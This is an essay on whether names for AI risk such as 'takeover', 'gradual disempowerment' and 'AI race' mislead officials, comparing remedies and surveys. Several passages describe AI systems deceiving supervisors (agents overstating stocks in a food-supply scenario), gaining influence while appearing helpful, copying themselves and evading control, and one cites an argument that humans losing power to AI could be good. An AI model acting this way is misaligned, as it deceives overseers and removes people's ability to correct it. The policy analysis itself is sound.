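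### The comparison nobody has published

No published experiment has given people the same description of an AI risk and randomly called it "takeover" for some and "gradual disempowerment" for others. One related study, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), describes an experiment in which people read about governments using AI for tax administration, welfare approvals and bail decisions. Some versions mention only the benefits, while others add a risk, such as officials being unable to fully contest the AI's decisions. The experiment measures people's sense of control and their willingness to delegate such tasks to AI, both of which matter for gradual disempowerment. But it doesn't test the effect of names, because the versions differ in what they tell people about the handover.

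No experiment has tested whether the name "takeover" steers people toward safety tests and off switches, or whether "gradual disempowerment" steers them toward protecting jobs and democratic institutions. Both effects are plausible because the descriptions that go with the names suggest different remedies, but people might choose the same policies after reading those descriptions under any name.

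The claim that "gradual disempowerment" makes people feel helpless is equally untested. Someone who learns about the problem and concludes that nothing can be done may be responding to the phrase, to the slow and scattered process it describes, or to the lack of a plan for stopping it. Renaming the problem would help if the phrase is the cause, but not if the missing plan is.

The gap in the evidence also doesn't show that the choice between these two names is harmless. People probably have a clearer idea of a killer robot than of "disempowerment", so wording could have a larger effect in an experiment on "disempowerment" than it did in the weapons survey.

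## Do "takeover" and "gradual disempowerment" name different problems?

If "takeover" and "gradual disempowerment" name the same danger, officials who choose a different remedy for each are reacting to the wording, but if the dangers differ, those officials may have understood the terms correctly.

"Takeover" describes something AI systems do and "disempowerment" describes what happens to people, so one event can be both. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines a takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. By this definition, every takeover disempowers people, but it remains to be settled whether people could also lose power without anything seizing it.

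### How people could lose power without a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could. They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people to do the work. A government that neglects its taxpayers, soldiers and clerks eventually harms itself. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every society so far.

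The rest of the argument follows from removing that need:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human labor and thought, so the economy, the culture and the state depend on people less.
2. People lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases count for less too.
3. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI pursues those results more effectively.
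4. Losses in one system weaken people's ability to correct the others.
5. People can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and in the end may be unable to secure even what they need to survive.

The state is one example of how this could work. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also relies on police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 conference version of the paper, points out that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. It could still hold elections but lose less by ignoring the voters.

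In the economy, people influence what companies make by spending their wages, but if machines do the work, most people have less to spend. In culture, ideas that leave their followers unable to work or survive have tended to die out, but that limit would disappear if AI systems produced and spread most ideas.

The fourth step makes the process hard to stop. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers could then spend some of those profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have more to spend the next time.

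Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI system that deceives anyone or seeks power. Managers and ministers can approve every step, and those who refuse on principle lose ground to competitors who go ahead.

The argument identifies pressures but doesn't establish how strong they are. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the feedback loops in the argument all make matters worse, as if people wouldn't organize against the process. Opposition could slow the process, reverse it or turn it into open conflict. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions how well economies and governments serve people today. If they do so less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, the means of correcting them may already be too weak to support the proposed remedies.

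### The remedies for each

Kulveit and colleagues first propose measuring the problem. Governments could track how much of a country's income goes to AI systems, how much popular culture AI produces and how large a role AI plays in writing laws. They could also limit AI's influence by reserving important decisions for people, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to support human participation.

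Other proposals would strengthen people's influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. Kulveit and colleagues also want research on how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human interests. They acknowledge that limits on AI would sacrifice some of its benefits, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade the limits.

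The remedies usually proposed for takeover apply to particular AI systems. Developers can test a model, contain it by restricting its access to other computers, and keep an off switch. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adds international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency response, similar to controls on nuclear weapons.

| Question | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
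|---|---|---|
| What should officials watch? | A model's dangerous abilities and attempts to deceive its developers | AI's share of income, culture and government work |
| How can people keep control? | Train, test and contain the model | Reserve decisions for people and limit or tax AI's role in the economy |
| What if control starts to slip? | Shut the model down and treat the event as an emergency | Restore human staff and institutions, since no single system is responsible |
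| Who has to act? | Mainly developers and the authorities that oversee them | Legislatures, employers and regulators in many fields |

A remedy for one danger may do nothing about the other. A tax on AI revenue would not stop a model that had copied itself to another company's computers. A safety test would not detect gradual disempowerment, because every model involved might be working as intended.

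Some remedies could help with both problems. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's article *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) argues that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment as well. Researchers disagree about what corrigibility means, but it is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The claim is too strong if the people in charge don't want to correct anything. A company could still replace its staff with perfectly corrigible machines because its competitors had done the same.

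### Earlier versions of the distinction

Researchers distinguished sudden from slow catastrophes years before Kulveit and colleagues coined the term "gradual disempowerment". In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the stereotype of AI catastrophe as a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly defeats humanity. He then described two other ways things could go wrong, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

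The "whimper" happens because AI is better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure. A police force can use AI to reduce reported crime, which is easier than preventing crime. At first people notice the difference and correct it. Later the force keeps its figures low by hiding information and suppressing complaints, and by then the system is too complex for people to fix.

Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the change was bad. Some countries might try to slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

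The "bang" comes from AI systems that seek influence. These systems would do well in training, since good behavior is an effective way to gain more responsibility. They might stay useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when many would fail or stop cooperating at once and people could not recover. If people had always fixed small failures promptly, they might never have seen a medium-sized failure alarming enough to make them prepare.

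Christiano's account only partly supports using separate names. The two failures have different causes, but the boundary between them is not sharp, and the "whimper" can quickly turn into the "bang". An official who prepared only for the "whimper" might be in the early stages of the "bang".

Kasirzadeh distinguishes more formally between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. The philosopher Toby Ord had described an existential catastrophe, which ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as "a single decisive event". A slow decline can't meet that definition, however bad the outcome, and giving accumulative risk its own name corrects that omission.

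In Kasirzadeh's example, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos and mass surveillance have destroyed public trust. None of these problems could end civilization alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, because governments are too weak and divided to cooperate.

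This scenario is gradual but ends in a sudden collapse, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no final event. The difference matters for remedies and for law. Emergency planning would help with a blackout. The attack might meet the single-incident test in American state laws, but the years of decline before it would not.

Kasirzadeh recommends that regulators in different fields share data and watch for the point at which separate problems begin to reinforce one another, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system. They would do this alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. The recommendation depends on the idea that there are two kinds of danger, but officials can follow it without deciding which is more likely.

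### Disempowerment of whom?

Tom Davidson raises the most serious objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate risk in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson argues that the convincing scenarios of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue the goals people intend, or leave a small group of people in power. The first kind resembles the familiar worry about takeover, and the second is already called power concentration.

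The economic part of the argument is the easiest to question. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income from that work still goes to the machines' owners, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax away more than half of that income. Most people might end up with very little, but humanity as a whole would still own the economy.

Davidson makes a similar point about the state. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If alignment worked, these leaders could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to agree to stop. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered even though alignment technically succeeds is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

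The objection depends partly on what "aligned" means, so some of the disagreement is about the word rather than about what would happen. An AI system that does what its developer wants is aligned in a common sense of the word, but if the developer wants market share, the system may help push people out of the economy. Stronger definitions require AI to act in the interests of humanity as a whole. If developers achieved that, little of the danger would remain.

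Ownership is also a weaker form of control than Davidson's argument suggests. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a co-author argued that serious disempowerment could happen without a takeover. Shareholders often know little about what their companies are doing, and many chief executives don't understand most of it either. English landowners kept their estates during the Industrial Revolution, but much of the new wealth went to other people.

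Matthew Barnett draws the opposite lesson from the same history in a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Most people now don't regard the aristocracy's loss of influence as a bad thing, and Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Davidson, too, thinks it could be a grave mistake never to hand decisions to AI that was better motivated and more competent than people. Both dispute the moral judgment that the word "disempowerment" implies.

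The name "gradual disempowerment" still has a use despite Davidson's objection. Davidson accepts that markets and cultural change could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it, and found the strongest version of the argument more convincing than expected. In that version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger.

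The name describes that process well but not its result, because "human disempowerment" suggests that everyone loses. An official who believes this may overlook both the people who stand to gain and remedies such as breaking up companies or limiting a government's emergency powers.

### A takeover can be slow

Another objection is that a takeover can be gradual. In Christiano's second scenario, AI systems gain influence over a long period by being useful and looking harmless. The takeover might end without violence, when a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

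One of Kulveit's co-authors accepts that the two risks overlap. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* (2026) places them on a spectrum, from an AI system suddenly seizing power to people gradually handing it over, with handovers caused by recklessness or neglect in between. The co-author also thinks the two could happen together, with competition leading companies to ignore warning signs until one of them builds a system that turns on people.

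It helps to separate how fast power moves from whether anyone gives it away:

| | AI systems seize power | People hand over power |
|---|---|---|
| In days or weeks | The usual picture of takeover | A government losing a war gives AI command of its forces |
| Over years | AI systems build up influence while appearing helpful | Gradual disempowerment |

"Takeover" and "gradual disempowerment" naturally describe only two of these four cases. Someone who knows only those names may assume that a seizure must be sudden and a handover must be slow. Overlooking a slow seizure is more worrying than overlooking a sudden handover, because an official who saw gradual change might conclude that no AI system was working against them and stop testing for deception.

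### What "slow takeoff" taught people to expect

The word "slow" has caused confusion before, in debates about AI "takeoff", the period in which AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many researchers used "slow takeoff" for a smooth climb and "fast takeoff" for a sudden jump. "Slow takeoff" sounds like a prediction that powerful AI is a long way off, but the term doesn't specify when the climb begins.

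A smooth takeoff can bring powerful AI sooner than a sudden one. Suppose that in one world AI speeds up AI research a little more each year and overtakes human researchers in year five. In another, AI is of little use in research until year ten, when a breakthrough lets it overtake human researchers within a month. The first takeoff is the "slow" one, though AI overtakes human researchers five years earlier. Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) with two curves, which show AI as more capable in the "slow" case until the curves meet.

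In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) admits to having misunderstood "slow takeoff" for a long time, predicts that the phrase will also confuse policymakers, and offers to bet on the consequences. Raemon suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would be accurate, but Raemon expects people to avoid such long words.

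Raemon had proposed a change seven years earlier, but researchers kept saying "slow". A clearer term may fail to replace a familiar one even among specialists who have heard the argument. One reader, however, replied that "fast" had always suggested the steepness of the curve, which is close to the intended meaning. Raemon's evidence is personal experience and arguments among colleagues, so it doesn't show how many people misread the term or whether any policy changed because of it.

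Some conclusions people draw from "slow" are reasonable. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains that a smooth climb in AI capabilities would make the danger obvious before it became extreme. Developers could study systems slightly less capable than people, and governments would have time to get involved. That follows from having intermediate stages to observe, but having those stages doesn't mean they will last for decades.

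The same confusion could affect "gradual disempowerment". Mowshowitz compares the phrase to "slow takeoff" and says the process is gradual only compared with the standard scenario. A process that takes five years is gradual compared with one that takes a weekend, but it is still fast for a legislature that needs three years to pass a law.

Davidson argues that preparing for a takeover or an AI-assisted coup is urgent because either might be impossible to resist by the time it was visible. Gradual disempowerment would be slower, so people would understand it better as it unfolded and could respond then, perhaps with the help of powerful AI. But waiting makes sense only if people can still respond once they understand the problem better, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process erodes their ability to respond.

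Nobody knows whether takeover or gradual disempowerment would happen faster. In the climate experiments, people judged a harm less serious when it looked gradual, so a name that emphasizes slowness could draw less attention to the risk during the years when a response would be easiest.

### A description or a brand?

Researchers have also argued about whether "gradual disempowerment" should become the name of a field. The phrase has spread quickly. According to *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, it appeals to people outside AI safety more than "rogue AI" does, but there is still a lot of confusion about what it means. The ten ways include the replacement of workers, "late stage" capitalism, evolution and the loss of human skills.

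The AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted that people would misuse the phrase "gradual disempowerment", and he intended to avoid it. He worried that people uncomfortable with the idea of AI takeover could talk about gradual disempowerment and still count themselves as part of the AI safety movement, even though their work might do nothing about much more powerful systems.

Ngo thought something similar had happened to Christiano's ideas, and cited a Vox article whose headline said AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*. In Ngo's view, Christiano had played down elements such as robot armies, and Vox played them down further. Ngo preferred headings such as "understanding power" for related research.

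A researcher who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper replied that this mostly did not match their experience. They argued that "understanding power" is a subject to study, while "gradual disempowerment" is a process that might occur, so one phrase cannot replace the other. If researchers stopped using the name for the process, they would have to invent another or stop thinking about it.

The co-author added that the authors already avoided using the phrase as a brand, though using it would often have been easier. When they encouraged wider research, they called the subject "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", meaning the stable states a society might reach after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The co-author also doubted that the idea was convenient for AI companies. Some supporters of the companies'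 safety work disliked it as a distraction, as did some people who expected AI to kill everyone soon.

Ngo then narrowed the objection, saying the phrase was acceptable for the specific danger but not as a headline for a group of people and ideas. Ngo agreed that "understanding power" was nowhere near an adequate replacement. "Empowering humans" might work better, Ngo said, if researchers developed it into a proper field, because it would address both takeover and gradual disempowerment.

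Another participant worried more that the phrase "gradual disempowerment" could become partisan. Because gradual disempowerment involves many small harms that people can already see, groups concerned mainly with those harms might adopt the phrase. One party could then become identified with the issue while the other opposed it. The state bills on AI and discrimination make this plausible, but nobody has shown that it is happening.

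The alternative names also have faults. "Post-AGI civilizational equilibria" leaves out who acts and who is to blame, which suits a research program, but few legislators would guess that it refers to a danger. "Empowering humans" states a goal, and a company could claim to be doing that by selling chatbots. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reportedly suggested "inexorable disempowerment" to avoid implying that the process is slow, but "inexorable" implies that nothing officials do can work.

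That last fault could matter because officials who came to believe that people could not resist disempowerment might not try, which would help make the belief true. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites the sociologists' example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

A reader of *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* gave a clearer example of a name suggesting a remedy. The article compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars but has a 1% chance of destroying the world each time someone presses it. The reader said that if AI systems pressed such buttons, people would call it a safety problem and try to take away their power. When humans press them, calling the problem "gradual disempowerment" suggests that the remedy is to keep humans in power. The reader preferred "human safety problems", which suggests finding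 out why people act dangerously and changing that.

### One scenario under both names

Suppose a country lets AI agents buy, ship and store its food. Five companies supply the agents, and ministers and managers approve every extension of the agents' role. The agents handle a third of the trade after three years and nearly all of it after four.

In the second year, an audit finds that people check fewer than 2 in 100 contracts. In the third, two agents overstate their stocks so that their companies keep the work. In the fourth, the government orders all the agents to stop while it investigates. They obey, but few people still know how to do the job. Deliveries fall by half within a week, and the government withdraws the order. Training enough people to replace the agents would take about three years.

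The table lists what an official might infer from each name alone. These inferences are plausible, but no survey has asked officials what they assume.

| | Inference from "takeover" | True here? | Inference from "gradual disempowerment" | True here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | AI systems acted together against human wishes | False: people approved every step, and the agents had no common plan | No AI system worked against people | False: two agents deceived their supervisors |
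| Pace | Control passed suddenly | False: it took four years | The change was slow and steady | False: most of it came in the last year |
| Warning | There was little or none | False: the audit came two years earlier | The signs were clear enough to prompt action in time | False: the audit was clear, but nobody treated it as urgent |
| Reversibility | People have lost control for good | False: they could regain it in about three years | People can stop whenever they choose | False: stopping halved food deliveries |

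Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of influence as effectively irreversible, so an official who had read them would not make the last mistake. The name alone does not convey this, and "gradual" may suggest that the loss can be reversed.

The official might demand a better off switch if they thought of the problem as a takeover, although the agents had already obeyed the order to stop. If they thought of it as gradual disempowerment, they might require companies to keep enough trained staff to run the food supply. Those staff would have let the government enforce its order, but keeping them would not have exposed the two agents that lied about their stocks. The official would also need the tests usually recommended against takeover to expose those agents.

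## Which other names for AI risk mislead?

Critics have made similar complaints about other names, including "race", "accident" and "rogue AI". Each name suggests who is acting, how fast events will move and what people should do. These suggestions may be false, but they do harm only if people believe them, and few critics have checked whether people do.

### How "race" entered American policy

"AI race" and "AI arms race" usually refer to competition between the United States and China. People who want to win use both names, and so do people who think trying to win is the danger.

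Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of falling behind China back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

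Companies and investors also cited the AI race to oppose safety rules at home. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

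In July 2025 the White House declared in *America's AI Action Plan* that the country was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Axios (2025) described the plan as permission for industry to move as fast as it wanted. Two months earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the arms race to China (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

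The argument was still in use in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and President Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports.

### One word, opposite policies

Some politicians say outright that a race calls for lighter regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Representative Brian Babin likewise argued in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race depended on smart policy rather than government control.

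These statements show how politicians defend a remedy, but the word "race" may not have led them to choose it. Many of the companies that invoked the race had a financial interest in what they asked for. Transformer found that OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

Chip export policy is good evidence that the name "race" does not determine the remedy. Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were trying to win the same race. The Biden administration took this to mean keeping advanced American chips out of China. David Sacks, a White House adviser under Trump, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. The government later allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under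 certain conditions.

Both policies aim for an American lead. Arbel and Tokson go too far in arguing that the race metaphor rules out cooperation on safety standards, slower development and treaties on military AI, because none of these helps a runner finish first. Transformer cites a report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, even though he had just written that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. "Arms race" also recalls the Cold War, when the superpowers both built more weapons and negotiated limits on them.

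Racing can also appeal to people who have given up on other remedies. In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) argues that regulating AI requires a shared morality Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small. Laffin's doubts about regulation come from a view of American society, so renaming the competition would not remove them.

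### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. In the space race, the United States could land on the Moon and declare victory, but when a country builds the best AI model, others can copy its advance. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Competitors knew where to look because OpenAI had shown that the method worked. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

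Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, which depend on factories and expertise that are hard to copy. A lead in AI might also last if AI systems could improve themselves, since the country ahead would then pull further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because improvements usually become harder to find, and because hardware and electricity would still limit progress. But Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. If they are right, an AI race could have something like a finish line.

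A race also needs at least two competitors trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. China's main plan for applying AI across its economy does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" toward it. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, but with far less money than their American rivals. Rendall and colleagues conclude that, judging by its public statements and actions, China does not yet appear intent on reaching superintelligence first.

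Defenders of the name can reply that the rivalry is real whatever role AGI has in China's plans. In July 2025 The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the Trump administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. Even Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead could make AI safer, because the country in front could give up some of its lead to do safety work. This is a serious argument for getting ahead, but it works only if the leader is willing to slow down, and someone who believes that slowing down means losing will never do so.

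"Rivalry" would therefore describe the relationship between the two countries more accurately than "race". The word "race" may also lead policymakers to focus on the wrong competitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, Congress could slow most of the leading competitors with a single law, without first getting China's agreement, though Chinese companies could use the time to catch up.

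The name "race" could also become accurate because people believe it. If each government thinks the other is racing, each has a reason to speed up and can point to the other's investment as proof. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai shortly after the White House published its plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

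### What an early experiment found

The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, tested messages about an arms race on 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in 2019. As the center's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three messages:

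- The nationalist message said the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message said that racing could lead both countries to deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning in the same words, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on both the dangers of AI and its potential to do good.

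Participants then judged one statement that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this might worsen the arms race, and another that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table uses the weighted percentages in the center's *Appendix B*.

| Message | People | Agree with military investment | Disagree with military investment | Agree with cooperation |
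|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

Only the war-risk message had a detectable effect, and only on support for military investment. The center reports a 27% decrease in agreement, but the share of people who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or roughly 0.16 standard deviations. The center's *Executive summary* more reasonably describes the decrease as slight.

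Even that small effect is uncertain. The common-humanity message contained the same warning and had no such effect, so either the quotation caused the difference or the result was partly chance. The experiment compared three messages with the control group on two statements, and chance alone would produce at least one gap this large in roughly one in ten such experiments.

The experiment also can't measure the name's effect, because every group, including the control group, read the words "AI arms race". But the results suggest that the name doesn't force people to choose between competing and cooperating. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), and 29% of those who favored cooperation also favored more military investment.

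The same survey did test names in another question, which asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. The choice of term made no significant difference, according to the center's *Appendix C*.

More recent polls show that many Americans care about leading in AI, but they don't show that Americans want to race. *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. The answer "extremely or very important" was more common among Republicans than Democrats (54% to 34%) and among people aged 65 and over than those under 30 (56% to 26%).

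In an earlier survey, 72% of Americans rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI at 6 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) takes this as broad agreement with the White House's view of a race. But someone can want the United States to lead and also want strict safety rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between policies that differed in several ways at once. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international regulation to national regulation.

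### "Misuse" and "accident"

Specialists often contrast misuse with accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend. Legislators drew a similar distinction in California's SB 53.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that "misuse" and "accident" both draw attention to the last step before the harm. "Misuse" points to the person who used the technology, so the obvious remedies are to restrict access and punish offenders. "Accident" points to the system that failed, so the obvious remedy is better engineering. Neither word prompts anyone to ask why people built or used a dangerous system.

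Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that stopping too often would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have changed any of that. Regulation or clear legal liability might have, by making the risk costly for Uber and its competitors alike.

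Some harms come from the incentives and pressures that people face, without anyone acting maliciously or anything malfunctioning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call these dangers structural. As an example, they cite the theory that Europe's railways contributed to the First World War because the timetables were so tightly linked that governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, and most of the decisions may have been defensive. Gradual disempowerment is better described as structural than as "misuse" or an "accident".

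Krueger (2023) also argues, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, that "accident" excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain who meant to destroy the world. Krueger thinks the culprits are more likely to be somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

Several readers disagreed about whether "accident" implies that nobody is at fault. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that implied no particular person or company had done wrong. Another reader noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had assigned plenty of blame. But a third reader said that road safety specialists were abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

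These readers reported how the words sounded to them, and they heard opposite things. Researchers could test this by describing the same AI failure as an "accident", a "failure" or "negligence" and asking people who should pay for the damage. Until someone does, the claim that "accident" excuses developers is only plausible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument is stronger because it depends less on what the words connote. A list of risks with only two headings can leave out causes that fit neither.

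The distinction between "accident" and "misuse" is still worth keeping because "accident" corrects a misconception. Steven Byrnes found that newcomers often assume AI could be catastrophic only if someone evil used it, even after hearing repeatedly that the developers might intend no harm. Officials could keep both words and add a heading for incentives and competition, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose.

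### "Rogue AI"

"Rogue" usually describes someone who has broken away from an authority, such as a rogue trader at a bank. Applied to AI, it suggests a machine that once served its makers and then turned against them. The remedy that comes to mind is to catch it and switch it off.

"Rogue AI" can fairly describe what an AI system does after it escapes control, but it describes the cause poorly. A system may seek power because of how its developers trained it, and it can act on this only with the access they gave it. One common list of catastrophic AI risks separates "rogue AIs" from AI races and from safety failures within organizations. A single disaster could involve all three, for example if a company skipped tests to beat a competitor and released a model that then evaded the company's control. Headlines about a "rogue AI" would describe only the last part.

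The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could lead people to make this mistake. Someone who hears that rogue agents hacked a company may ask what was wrong with the agents before asking why OpenAI's containment failed. Krueger also worries that people will confuse the concern with a familiar science fiction plot, in which an AI suddenly becomes conscious and pursues its own goals. Someone who finds that plot absurd may dismiss the risk.

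No experiment has tested whether "rogue" shifts blame from companies to machines. Hou and colleagues' null result on human-like language gives some reason to doubt that the word greatly changes what readers believe about AI, though whom they blame is a separate question. The state laws on catastrophic risk also make such a shift unlikely, because they require the developer to report even when a model evades its control.

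### "Existential risk"

Many people take "existential risk" to mean human extinction. Philosophers such as Toby Ord use it more broadly, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship could qualify even if nobody died. An official who assumes the narrower meaning might class the risk of such a dictatorship as less urgent.

Specialists also disagree about how much the term should cover. In the discussion of his article, Krueger argued that people should focus squarely on extinction, because lesser harms easily become political and make coordination harder. Rob Bensinger wanted the term to include global totalitarianism and other permanent damage to humanity's future. The best-known public statement on the subject, which many experts signed in 2023, avoids the ambiguity. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI".

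Even the broad definition of "existential" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 100 million people might not be existential in the philosophers' sense, but no government would treat it as minor. The word is meant to pick out the worst risks, but policymakers may come to take only those risks seriously.

There is little sign that the term "existential risk" leads people to dismiss smaller harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, stories about existential risk did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In a 2018 survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, participants rated the importance of 13 problems. 53% called preventing AI failures that could kill at least a tenth of humanity very important, the lowest share for any problem, compared with 64% for data privacy. Participants had not read the term "existential risk",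 so the survey doesn't test its effect, but the results suggest that the public doesn't tend to dismiss smaller harms. The state laws on catastrophic risk also set thresholds far below extinction.

### The names compared

In the table, "textual analysis" means the evidence comes from how laws, speeches and official documents use a name. "Argument" means critics have explained how a name could mislead without measuring whether it does.

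| Name | What it suggests | What it can obscure | Basis for the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, arms race | Two countries are nearing a finish line, so slowing down means losing | Competition among American companies and shared interests in safety | Textual analysis; no experiment has varied the name |
| Misuse | A malicious person is to blame, so restrict access and punish | Pressure on people who mean no harm | Argument |
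| Accident | A system failed unexpectedly, so improve the engineering | Negligence and commercial pressure | Argument, with disagreement about what people hear |
| Structural risk | Incentives are to blame | Particular people who could have acted differently | Argument |
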